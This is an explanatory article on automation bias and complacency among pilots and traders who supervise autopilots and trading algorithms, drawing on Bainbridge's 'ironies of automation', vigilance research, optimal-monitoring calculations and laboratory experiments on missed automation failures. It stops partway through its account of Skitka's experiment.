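# Automation bias in aviation and finance: what happens when pilots and traders become supervisors of machines

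## From flying and trading by hand to supervising machines

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It matters most in jobs where a machine does most of the work but a person is responsible for the result, such as flying airliners and trading securities. An autopilot can fly most of a flight, and a trading program can buy a million shares without anyone handling individual orders. Pilots and traders who used to do this work by hand now set up the machine, watch it, and have to step in when it goes wrong.

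Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and intervenes when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of air traffic control, gives the usual reasons for keeping a person in this role. No designer can foresee every situation, complex systems sometimes fail, and people adapt better to the unexpected. These reasons leave open whether people are good at waiting and watching. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the tasks its designers could not automate.

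### One approach, flown two ways

When an airliner descends through cloud towards a runway, two radio beams mark its path. The localizer gives the line of the runway, and the glideslope gives the angle of descent, usually about three degrees. A pilot flying by hand keeps one hand on the control column or side stick and the other on the thrust levers, and repeatedly checks the instruments for attitude, airspeed, altitude and distance from the beams. If the aircraft is left of the localizer, the pilot banks right, then levels the wings before reaching the line to avoid overshooting it. Raising the nose to correct a low path reduces speed, so the pilot must also add thrust. Extending the flaps and landing gear adds drag, and each change requires another correction.

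*Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses the turn onto the localizer beam to illustrate how much hand-flying involves. The pilot has to combine speed, altitude, bank and pitch with the distance from the beam and the rate of closing on it, while talking to the other pilot and to air traffic control. This is hard work, but a pilot flying this way can hardly avoid knowing the airspeed, because every correction depends on it.

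On an automated approach, the same pilot does most of the work early. The crew enter the route, the runway and the speeds into the flight management system, a computer that handles navigation and performance. The autopilot moves the control surfaces and the autothrottle adjusts the engines. The pilot presses a button to arm the approach, and when the aircraft meets the localizer, the autopilot turns onto it and follows the glideslope down. The pilot still calls for flaps and gear, checks that each stage begins when it should, and usually disconnects the autopilot to land. According to the FAA, airline pilots on average fly by hand for only a small portion of flight time, mostly at takeoff and landing.

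Airliners carry two pilots, and one of their titles has changed with the work. The industry used to call the pilot not at the controls the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA endorsed "pilot monitoring" instead, reasoning that a title should describe what a person does. The other pilot is still called the "pilot flying", and is still responsible for the flight path, even when the autopilot is on.

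### One large order, worked two ways

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 500,000 shares in a company whose shares trade two million times a day. Sending the whole order to the market at once would drive up the price the fund pays. A trader working the order by hand buys a few thousand shares, waits to see whether the price moves, telephones a dealer who may have a seller, holds back when others seem to have noticed, and buys faster when a large offer appears. Trading of this kind, on an exchange floor or by telephone, was once the norm in American shares. Automated order matching has mostly replaced it, as the legal scholars Rauterberg and Mahoney describe.

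An execution algorithm is a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market by set rules. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the SEC (2014), distinguish these programs from high-frequency trading, in which firms trade very rapidly for their own profit. In the data that Beason and Wahal (2020) assembled for *Trading Algorithms*, the trader's "parent" order specifies only a quantity, a start and end time and perhaps a limit on price or volume. The algorithm turns it into "child" orders, each with its own price, venue, lifetime and instruction on how much of it to display. The 2.3 million parent orders in the data led to 300 million child submissions, about 130 for each parent and more than any trading desk could have typed.

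An order router is a program that chooses where to send each order. SEC staff describe brokers choosing among exchanges, alternative trading systems (private venues) and off-exchange market makers. A market-making program continually offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread between the two prices, a strategy that the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* classes as passive. Human specialists once did this work on the exchange floor, quoting prices and tracking how much stock they had accumulated.

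Automation has brought real gains. Some airspace procedures demand such precision that pilots must use the autopilot, and the FAA expects them to know when. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) credits algorithms with improving many measures of market quality in normal conditions, although some types may make periods of stress worse. The table lists the gains alongside the work that remains.

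| Automated work | Gain over hand work | Targets the person sets | What the person watches and diagnoses | How the person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an approach | Steadier path and speed; more time for radio, weather and planning | Route, runway, altitude, speed, mode | Flight path, airspeed, active modes; whether an odd movement comes from a setting or a fault | Changes mode, or disconnects and flies by hand |
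| Executing a large order | Hundreds of small orders without typing; steady pace | Quantity, period, price and volume limits | Progress, prices paid, market conditions; whether slow buying reflects the market or the program | Changes the limits, pauses the program, finishes by hand |
| Routing orders | Fast comparison of many venues | Permitted venues and routing rules | Rejected, duplicate or misdirected orders | Removes a venue or shuts the router down |
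| Market making | Quotes that follow the market within fractions of a second | Spread, order size, largest permitted position | Accumulated position, losses, stale prices | Widens or withdraws quotes, then reduces the position |

### Degrees and modes

The degree of automation is how much of a task, from gathering information to acting on it, the machine performs. The National Research Council reproduces a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step 1 the computer gives no help. At step 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at step 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at step 7 the computer acts first and then informs the person. At step 10 the person has no role. An execution algorithm is near step 7 for its child orders, because the trader sees them only after they have been sent. The trader can still halt the remaining orders.

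Cockpits fit such a ladder less neatly because pilots can switch the autopilot and autothrottle on or off independently. The FAA advises airlines against defining rigid levels for this reason. A pilot needs to know at any moment which mode is active, because the mode determines what the automatic system controls and which target it follows. For example, in one mode the autopilot holds airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. In another, the autothrottle holds airspeed by changing thrust, which leaves the nose free to control height. The same dip in speed calls for a different response in each mode, so a pilot who is mistaken about which one is active can misinterpret the behavior of an aircraft that is working normally.

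The flight mode annunciator, a strip of text on the instrument panel, shows the active modes. The FAA describes a pilot who changes the flight management system's instructions and expects a level turn to the right. Instead, the aircraft starts rolling left, adds power and pitches up. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies back to the intended path. A mistaken entry could cause this even if all the equipment was working.

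Trading programs have modes too. One mode might spread an order evenly over the day, while another buys a fixed share of market volume. On a quiet day the two can look alike. If volume suddenly triples, the second buys three times as fast, and a trader who thinks the first is running will suspect a fault.

### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Automation complacency means checking an automated system so rarely that the operator notices its failures late or never. A pilot who has watched an autothrottle hold speed on hundreds of approaches might check the airspeed every half minute instead of every few seconds, and find it 20 knots too low. A trader might check an algorithm's progress once an hour and discover that it had finished the whole day's buying before lunch.

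Automation bias concerns what people do with a machine's output, however often they look at it. A crew might take a landing speed from the computer without comparing it with a rough speed for the aircraft's weight. A trader might accept a program's estimate of what an order will cost without looking at the shares on offer. People acquire this habit easily because both outputs are usually right.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, count reduced vigilance among the effects of automation bias, which makes complacency part of it rather than a separate problem. Separating the two is still useful because researchers can measure complacency by recording where and how often people look, but to measure bias they have to find out what people believed and which evidence they used.

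Omission and commission errors are events that an investigator can put a time to, while complacency and bias are tendencies. An omission error is a failure to act because the automated system gave no warning. For example, a crew may carry on when the fuel gauges show one wing tank draining faster than the other but no alert sounds. A trader may leave a program running when the screen shows that a position has passed the firm's limit but no alarm has gone off. Either tendency can cause such an error, since the person may not have looked, or may have looked and taken the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

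A commission error occurs when someone follows an automated system's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. For example, a flight management system guides the aircraft towards an altitude below the one printed on the approach chart, and the pilots let it descend. In a trading room, a program recommends a sale based on a frozen price feed, and the trader sells even though the exchange's own display shows a different price. A pilot who follows bad advice with no way of knowing it is bad has not made a commission error.

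Someone is "out of the loop" when they lack current knowledge of a process because a machine has been controlling it. The pilot on the automated approach, for example, no longer keeps track of airspeed simply by flying the plane by hand. A user's "first failure" is the first time they experience an automated system failing. Until then, they have only seen automation work, so findings about people who have already seen it fail may not apply to them.

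### Seconds, thousands of orders, and the option of stopping

Aircraft and markets differ in ways that limit how far evidence from one applies to the other. The most obvious difference is how much time people have to react. After a cockpit failure, the crew often has seconds to minutes to respond, and sometimes much longer. A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders in a second. If a trader takes ten seconds to notice something odd and reach for the controls, a program sending 1,000 orders a second will have sent 10,000 more.

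Trading firms therefore do not rely on the trader alone. They also use pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market, for example because the order is too large or its price is far from the last trade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) puts such checks first, and adds real-time alerts for signs of disorderly trading and further controls after the trade. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms it examined. At many of the firms, an order that failed a check could not leave the internal gateway. Pre-trade controls work in microseconds and are not affected by boredom, but they catch only problems for which someone has set a limit.

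The other difference is what happens after a person intervenes. A kill switch stops an algorithm's trading and may cancel its open orders. A European Commission regulation requires investment firms to be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue they use. Completed trades stand, so a firm that stops its program may be left holding shares it never wanted. But once the program has stopped, people can take time to think.

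Pilots cannot pause a flight to study a problem. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes the case of Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose engine burst soon after takeoff from Singapore in November 2010. The crew spent more than 90 minutes working through alerts, some of which directed them to repeat the same actions, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. Eventually they set the alerts aside, worked out what still functioned, and landed safely. When an autopilot switches off, the pilot immediately needs the skill to fly by hand, as the crew of Air France 447 did when theirs disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009. A trader needs much less manual skill to press a kill switch, though knowing when to press it may be just as hard.

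### What automation bias is not

When an automated system is involved in a disaster, people have often trusted it too much, but other things go wrong too.

A software fault is a defect in the program, not a bias. It may give a supervisor something to miss, but it can harm the firm however alert its staff are. The American broker Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012 began with such a fault in its order router. Kahn and colleagues describe a case outside trading in which fault and bias are easy to tell apart. The British Post Office's faulty accounting system produced false shortfalls, and the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement followed. People showed bias when they accepted these shortfalls despite substantial evidence to the contrary, preferring to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

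A slip is a mistake in carrying out an intention, such as typing the wrong number. The machine then carries out the instruction as entered. Slips are common enough in cockpits that the FAA wants crews to check each other's entries, and it cites an airline industry sample in which pilots failed to notice 44% of these errors. This figure does not measure automation bias, because some of those crews may have trusted the computer's output too readily, while others may have been busy or have misread the number twice.

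Some systems are too fast for anyone to supervise. If the harm is complete before an attentive, competent person could have seen and understood it, the fault lies in the design of the job or in the missing automatic limits. A trader's failure to stop a program within half a second, for example, is not evidence of complacency. Parts of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 may have been too fast to supervise in this way. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by roughly 1,000 points during the day, and the Congressional Research Service (2014) recounts that investigators looked at the role of high-frequency trading.

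Real events mix slips, software faults, machine speed and automation bias, and a timeline helps to separate them. Suppose a trader makes a slip and types 500,000 shares instead of 50,000. The algorithm buys as instructed, so there is no software fault, and if it buys 20,000 shares in the first second, nobody could have prevented that by watching. Twenty minutes later, the screen shows a position several times what the client asked for. Automation bias comes in only at this point, when the trader takes the lack of an alarm as a sign that all is well and lets the program run.

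## Theories of why people miss the failures of reliable machines

Engineers automate a task partly because a machine does it more reliably than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined this contradiction in process industries such as power generation, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one might expect. Her main example is that the more advanced a control system is, the more important its human operator may be.

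### How automation weakens the person who supervises it

Bainbridge argues that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Operators are also left with whatever tasks the designers could not automate, and nobody planned that mix of tasks with a person in mind. The operator must watch for signs that the automatic system has gone wrong and, when it has, take over or call someone more experienced.

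Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a plant from one output level to another. Experienced operators needed few actions to bring the output quickly and smoothly to the new level, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without practice, especially the sense of how much to correct and when, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. After the autopilot disconnects, such a pilot might pull the nose up too far, then push it down too far. The pilot then has to work out whether each odd movement of the aircraft comes from the original fault or from their own last correction. People also tend to take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Simulator tests have since measured how much flying skill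 pilots lose.

Operators need to know how a process behaves to diagnose its faults, and Bainbridge argues that this knowledge also fades. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice leaves them with little they can use. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Trading firms could face the same problem if their senior staff learned the market by working orders themselves and their junior staff have only supervised algorithms.

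Even an expert needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what was going on. They used that time to make predictions and decisions they could draw on later in the shift. Someone who hasn't been controlling the process lacks this preparation, and must act on minimal information until they have had time to check and think. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects may have only seconds to work out what the aircraft is doing.

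Bainbridge's last difficulty is that a person cannot fully check a computer's decisions. If fixed rules can settle a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The person cannot confirm in real time that the computer has followed its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the computer has the job because human judgment was not good enough, the person has no clear basis for rejecting its answer. Bainbridge called this kind of checking an "impossible task". A trader supervising an execution algorithm can see whether the average price looks reasonable, but cannot tell whether the 74th child order should have gone to a different exchange.

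Automatic control can also hide a fault while it develops. When a fault pushes a controlled quantity off target, the controller pushes it back, so the reading that the operator watches stays steady. Bainbridge wrote that automation can "camouflage" such a failure until it is beyond control. Suppose fuel is leaking from an airliner's left wing. The wing gets lighter and tends to rise, and the autopilot holds the aircraft level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll, further and further. A pilot holding a conventional control column would feel the growing effort needed. With the autopilot on, the aircraft flies straight until the autopilot reaches the limit of what it can correct and disconnects, and then the aircraft starts to roll. Something similar can happen in a market. If sellers withdraw, a program set to buy 10% of traded volume can keep to that share by paying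 higher and higher prices, and a trader who watches only the progress bar will see nothing wrong.

Bainbridge's paper makes an argument without reporting a new experiment, and some of the studies she cites complicate that argument. One found that people controlling a single quantity did better by hand, but that overall control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but in more depth when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. An autopilot can therefore help a pilot handle an emergency if the pilot notices it. Bainbridge also did not portray operators as lazy. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

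### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge's claims about noticing faults are based on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began this work during the Second World War, when the air force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

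Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She wrote that monitoring for unlikely faults was "humanly impossible", so automatic alarms had to do it. That leaves the problem of who notices when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings at intervals does not solve it, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Her wording is stronger than Mackworth's results, though, since the people he tested became less likely to notice a signal over time but still noticed many.

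Psychologists disagree about what causes the decline in vigilance. Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people watching a dull display stop making an effort and carry on mindlessly. If so, they should find the work undemanding. Grier, Warm and colleagues tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), using two types of vigilance task and questionnaires on workload and stress. They concluded that the decline comes from the limits of effortful attention. On this account, watching is tiring even when the watcher seems to be doing nothing, and telling a tired person to concentrate harder is unlikely to help for long. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), a commentary on theories of attention, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans.

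The vigilance decrement explains missed failures better in some supervisory work than in other work. The fifth hour of an ocean crossing and a trader's quiet afternoon with one slow order running are both a lot like watching Mackworth's dial. But an approach to a busy airport lasts only minutes, which the pilots spend talking to controllers, extending flaps and running through checklists. If they miss a falling airspeed then, it is probably because they have too much to do.

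### Trust and competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, offer an explanation that also covers busy periods. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems centered on attention. A person with several tasks cannot watch them all at once, and an automated task is the easiest to neglect because it continues when ignored, while manual tasks stop. The degree of neglect depends partly on trust. A pilot who trusts the autothrottle completely will spend more time on the radio, the chart and other traffic, and less on the airspeed.

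In their model, people are more likely to neglect a machine when they tend to trust technology, when the machine has been consistent, and when the situation leaves little attention to spare. Experience then strengthens this tendency. For example, a pilot might check the airspeed a little less often than usual during a busy approach. Because the autothrottle almost always works, nothing bad happens, and the pilot learns to skip a few more checks next time. After hundreds of approaches, the pilot hardly checks at all, without ever having decided to stop.

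A pilot who noticed a failure would trust the machine less and check it more. But a very reliable machine may run for years before its first failure, and by then the pilot may be checking it less than ever.

The model also covers cases where someone looks at the right instrument but does not take in what it shows. A pilot who expects the airspeed to be correct may glance at it and not register the number, much as Bainbridge's operators could log readings without noticing them. People can therefore make both omission and commission errors even when they have looked at the evidence.

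Parasuraman and Manzey describe their model as a framework for further research, and it does not predict how often a given pilot will look at a given dial. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that researchers understood when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, for example by handing control back to the operator from time to time, but had no strong psychological theory of it. To address this gap, the paper presents a computational model of how people perform under automation. Researchers can compare the output of such a model with what people do.

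### Why people accept a machine's answer

Failing to look can explain many omission errors, but not why someone would follow a machine's advice when contrary evidence is in plain view. Psychologists have proposed three causes: people save effort, they credit the machine with authority, and they share responsibility with it.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who did much of the early work on automation bias in the 1990s, described it as a shortcut. People do what the computer recommends, which takes almost no time or concentration, instead of comparing the recommendation with all the other evidence.

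People may also believe that a computer has more information than they do and analyzes it better. A trader who sees that a program's estimate of a fair price differs from the price on the exchange's display may assume that the program has already taken the displayed price into account. The people who believed the Post Office's accounting system over hundreds of sub-postmasters may have reasoned the same way.

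The idea of shared responsibility comes from research on groups. People often put in less effort in a group than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and they may treat a machine as another member of the group. A pilot may watch less carefully for high ground because the aircraft has a terrain warning system. The cockpit also has a second pilot, and most trading firms have a risk department, so everyone involved can assume that someone or something else is checking.

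The cause matters because each one suggests a different remedy. If people are saving effort, they should follow bad advice less often when contrary evidence is easy to find, and more often when they are busy. If they are deferring to authority, easier access to that evidence may not help much, but learning where the machine is weak should. If the cause is shared responsibility, making one person answerable for the result should help. All three causes may be present in a real cockpit, and it is not possible to tell from the error alone which of them mattered.

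### When checking less often makes sense

Saving effort is often sensible, however, because a pilot who stares at a reliable autothrottle neglects something else. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that there is a best rate of checking, which depends on how often the machine fails and what other work needs attention. In their view, only people who check less often than this are complacent, and people who check more often are too skeptical. Even someone who checks at the best rate will miss some failures, because a failure can begin and do its damage between two checks. A missed failure is therefore not enough to show complacency, and an investigator also needs to know how often the person checked and how often they should have.

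The simplest version of the rule is to check when:

**failure probability × loss × chance of catching it > cost of checking**

Here the failure probability is the chance that something is wrong at the moment of the check, and the loss is what the person would save by catching it. As an invented example, suppose a trading program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being at fault, the fault would cost $50,000, and a check would catch it 80% of the time. The check is worth $40 on average. If it takes $10 worth of attention from the trader's other work, the trader should make it. If the program becomes ten times as reliable, the same check is worth only $4, and the trader should skip it.

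The trader should still check eventually, because the longer it has been since the last look, the more likely it is that something has gone wrong and the longer the fault may have been running. Suppose that each check costs *c*, the program fails *λ* times an hour, an unnoticed failure loses *k* an hour, and every check catches any failure that has occurred. Someone who checks every *T* hours spends *c/T* an hour on checking. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so failures cost *λkT*/2 an hour. The total cost is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives:

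***T* = √(2*c*/*λk*)**

Suppose a check costs $1 and the program fails once in 1,000 hours, losing $72,000 for each hour the failure lasts (these numbers are also invented). The best interval between checks is then ten minutes. If the program becomes ten times as reliable, the best interval rises to about 32 minutes. It is therefore sensible for the trader to check a third as often, but checking only twice a day would be complacent.

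Different assumptions about the trade-offs in monitoring can lead to a different answer. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. In this model, the best pattern of checking is the same however reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently. If the model has the trade-offs right, efficient use of attention cannot fully explain how these people behaved.

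People may also fail to check at the best rate because they learn little about rare failures from their own experience. If a system fails once in 1,000 approaches on average, a pilot has a 37% chance of flying 1,000 approaches without a failure. If it fails once in 100,000, the chance is 99%. A pilot who has seen no failures in 1,000 approaches cannot tell from that record which system they have, yet by the formula above, the best interval between checks is ten times as long for the more reliable one.

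Traders may check their machines less often than is best for everyone else, because each check takes some of the trader's attention, while the firm and its clients bear most of the losses from a trading disaster. Pilots have a stronger reason to check, since they are on the aircraft.

### Fewer failures, missed more often

Suppose that better automation does make people worse at monitoring. It can still reduce harm, as this example with invented numbers shows.

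| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Share of failures missed | 20% | 70% |
| Failures missed | 20 | 7 |

The number of missed failures falls from 20 to 7 with the newer system, even though its supervisor misses a much larger share of them. An experiment that measured only that share would make the newer system look dangerous. Because the share is 3.5 times as high, the newer system leads to fewer missed failures if it is more than 3.5 times as reliable. With the tenfold improvement in the table, even a supervisor who missed every failure would miss only 10, half as many as with the older system.

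This calculation treats all missed failures as equally bad. If a missed failure in the newer system does more than about 2.9 times the harm of one in the older system, the newer system loses its advantage. On Bainbridge's argument, that could happen because a fault that the automation has been hiding may be far advanced when it appears, and a supervisor who is out of practice may handle a fault badly even after noticing it. The remaining failures may also be the hardest to understand, if the designers have already fixed the simple ones. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

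### Is complacency a scientific concept?

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea about the mind that people mistake for a scientific explanation. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. For example, if investigators say a crew missed a falling airspeed because of complacency, but their only evidence of complacency is that the crew missed it, the explanation is circular.

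Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that no evidence could prove such an explanation wrong. If recordings showed that the crew had looked at the airspeed often, someone could still say that they had looked complacently. Parasuraman and Manzey's later suggestion that people can look without taking in what they see is open to the same objection, unless researchers can tell independently when this happens. Finally, Dekker and Hollnagel objected that people apply folk models far too widely. For example, an experiment in which volunteers monitor a simulated engine may do little to explain why a trading firm lost money.

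Some researchers proposed focusing more on how people perform and less on uncertain states of mind. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, had already criticized engineers for dividing up work by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They argued that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, later accused human factors, the study of how people work with machines, of treating people as unreliable components. They argue that systems work only because people adjust what they do to make up for design flaws. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal accidents involving software that could push the nose down. Pilots did not know that the software existed, so they could not have been complacent about it.

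In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics and defended the concepts of mental workload, trust in automation and situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on. They argued that researchers can measure all three by observing behavior, recording bodily responses and asking people for ratings. The concepts are also distinct from performance, which answers the charge of circularity. For example, a pilot can have a very high workload and still fly well. Parasuraman and colleagues also rejected the claim that no evidence could count against these concepts, pointing to a large body of experiments.

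Their reply defends three concepts and is convincing on workload and trust, but complacency, the example Dekker and Hollnagel chose, is not one of the three. Measuring trust is not enough to measure complacency, because a person can trust a machine and still check it. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, treat the two as similar but distinct. They define complacency as sub-optimal monitoring and offer a questionnaire to measure a person's general tendency towards it. Researchers can test whether people with high scores miss more failures. But they cannot use a questionnaire to determine how much monitoring would have been optimal, so they still need the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for.

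An experimenter can set such a standard in advance, change only the machine's reliability, and record how often people look. If people look often enough but still miss failures, complacency in this sense is the wrong explanation, so evidence can refute the claim. Accident investigators seldom have records this good. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reports Innes-Jones's recommendation that investigators drop the label and instead ask how the people involved perceived the risk and how much of it they were prepared to tolerate.

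## Laboratory tests of how often people notice automation failures

In a laboratory, researchers can decide when a machine fails, give the same problem to people working without the machine, and count how many in each group notice the problem. Two American researchers who ran such a test in 1989 expected to find complacency but mostly did not find it.

### An early test that found little difference

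In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 university students played air traffic controller for two hours. Each student watched a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft on two flight paths and a label next to each aircraft showing its altitude and speed. The hard part was spotting two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant comparing the numbers again and again. Half the students did this unaided. The other half had a computer that flagged such pairs. The researchers told these students that the computer would miss a few and that they were its backup.

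The computer missed two conflicts, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end. Students with the computer noticed them 35 times out of 40, and students without it noticed them 36 times out of 40. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the aided students would search less and so miss more. With groups this small, a real difference could go undetected. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 11 percentage points fewer misses with the computer to 16 points more, which still rules out a collapse in monitoring.

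The computer slowed students down the first time it failed. Aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the conflict, compared with 14.1 for unaided students. Two airliners closing at a combined 900 knots would get about 3.5 nautical miles nearer to each other in those extra 14 seconds. At the second failure, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, too close to tell apart.

The gap closed because the unaided students got slower, probably from spending nearly two hours comparing numbers. Their average time across all the same-altitude events rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. The aided students hardly got faster, so the closed gap does not show that the first failure taught them to be careful.

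Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students took their role as backup seriously, and both groups reported similar effort. Another possible explanation is that all the students' work was on one radar screen, so they had little reason to neglect it.

### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty participants fly a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a moving target centered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, and the participant had to catch it.

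The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of engine malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants whose routine had constant reliability noticed 33% of its failures, while those whose routine varied in reliability noticed 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes of automatic control.

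When monitoring the engine gauges was the participants' only task, they noticed nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. So hard-to-read gauges do not explain the misses, and neither does boredom alone. People missed failures when they had other work to do and the routine's reliability stayed constant. High reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because the constant group included people whose routine consistently performed poorly. Perhaps people decide early how often a machine needs checking and reconsider only when its behavior changes.

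Whether catching 33% of failures counts as complacency depends on how much more checking would have hurt performance on the other tasks. The people with a varying routine had the same three tasks and caught more than twice as many failures. Unless this made them fly worse, the others could have checked more without flying worse, and they were complacent even by Moray and Inagaki's strict definition.

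The experiment also explains why Thackray and Touchstone found so little. Their students had a demanding job, but the aid was in the same place as the work it was meant to help with. A pilot's situation on a busy approach is more like that of the 1993 participants.

### When the machine fails only once

The engine routine in the 1993 experiment failed repeatedly, so participants had many chances to learn that they needed to watch it. In an experiment Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1996, the machine failed just once per session, and only about half of the participants who were handling several tasks noticed.

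Researchers use the term "first-failure effect" when people cope worse with an automated system's first failure than with later ones. Averaging results over many failures can obscure this effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that people miss the first failure half the time and each later failure 10% of the time. An experiment with 20 failures per person would report that people miss 12% of them. For airline pilots who may each see only one such failure in a career, the relevant figure is 50%.

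In part of their research, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested whether each participant could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants flew by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. The researchers' two studies also examined the effects of system reliability, monitoring complexity, and participants' trust and experience with the system.

Studying how people respond to their first automation failure takes many participants, because each person can have only one. If 10 out of 20 participants notice it, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Comparing two designs this way takes many more people than it would if everyone faced dozens of failures. Most laboratories therefore use frequent failures, so they learn more about people who have already seen the automation fail than about those who haven't.

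### Looking without noticing

In the 1993 layout, the engine gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the tracking task in the center. Participants might have missed failures only because they were looking elsewhere. If so, moving the gauges should have solved the problem.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, put the automated task in the center of the display, but people whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it poorly. Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the gauges over the tracking task, so that anyone steering was looking at almost the same spot, but this did not eliminate poor monitoring either.

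These results support Parasuraman and Manzey's later suggestion that people can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows. They also partly address Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that such explanations cannot be proved wrong. If a central display had restored good monitoring, failure to look would have been the better explanation.

The evidence is still indirect. People are more likely to look at a gauge placed near their line of sight, but its position does not prove that they looked at the relevant gauge when it mattered. Someone following a moving target may also concentrate so hard on it that they ignore everything around it, automated or not. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to record eye movements and compare people who look equally often at an automated gauge and a manual one.

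The results suggest that designers need to do more than put information where it is easier to see. If a trading firm moves the position total next to the order window, its traders may still not read it.

### Missing warnings and wrong advice

All of these experiments tested whether people notice something the machine has missed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) also tested what people do when the machine gives them wrong advice. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

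Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, a little over an hour in total. They kept a target centered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid gave no warning for six of the 100 events, and for another six it recommended a response that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

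Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce. Students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, but her averages work out to 59%.)

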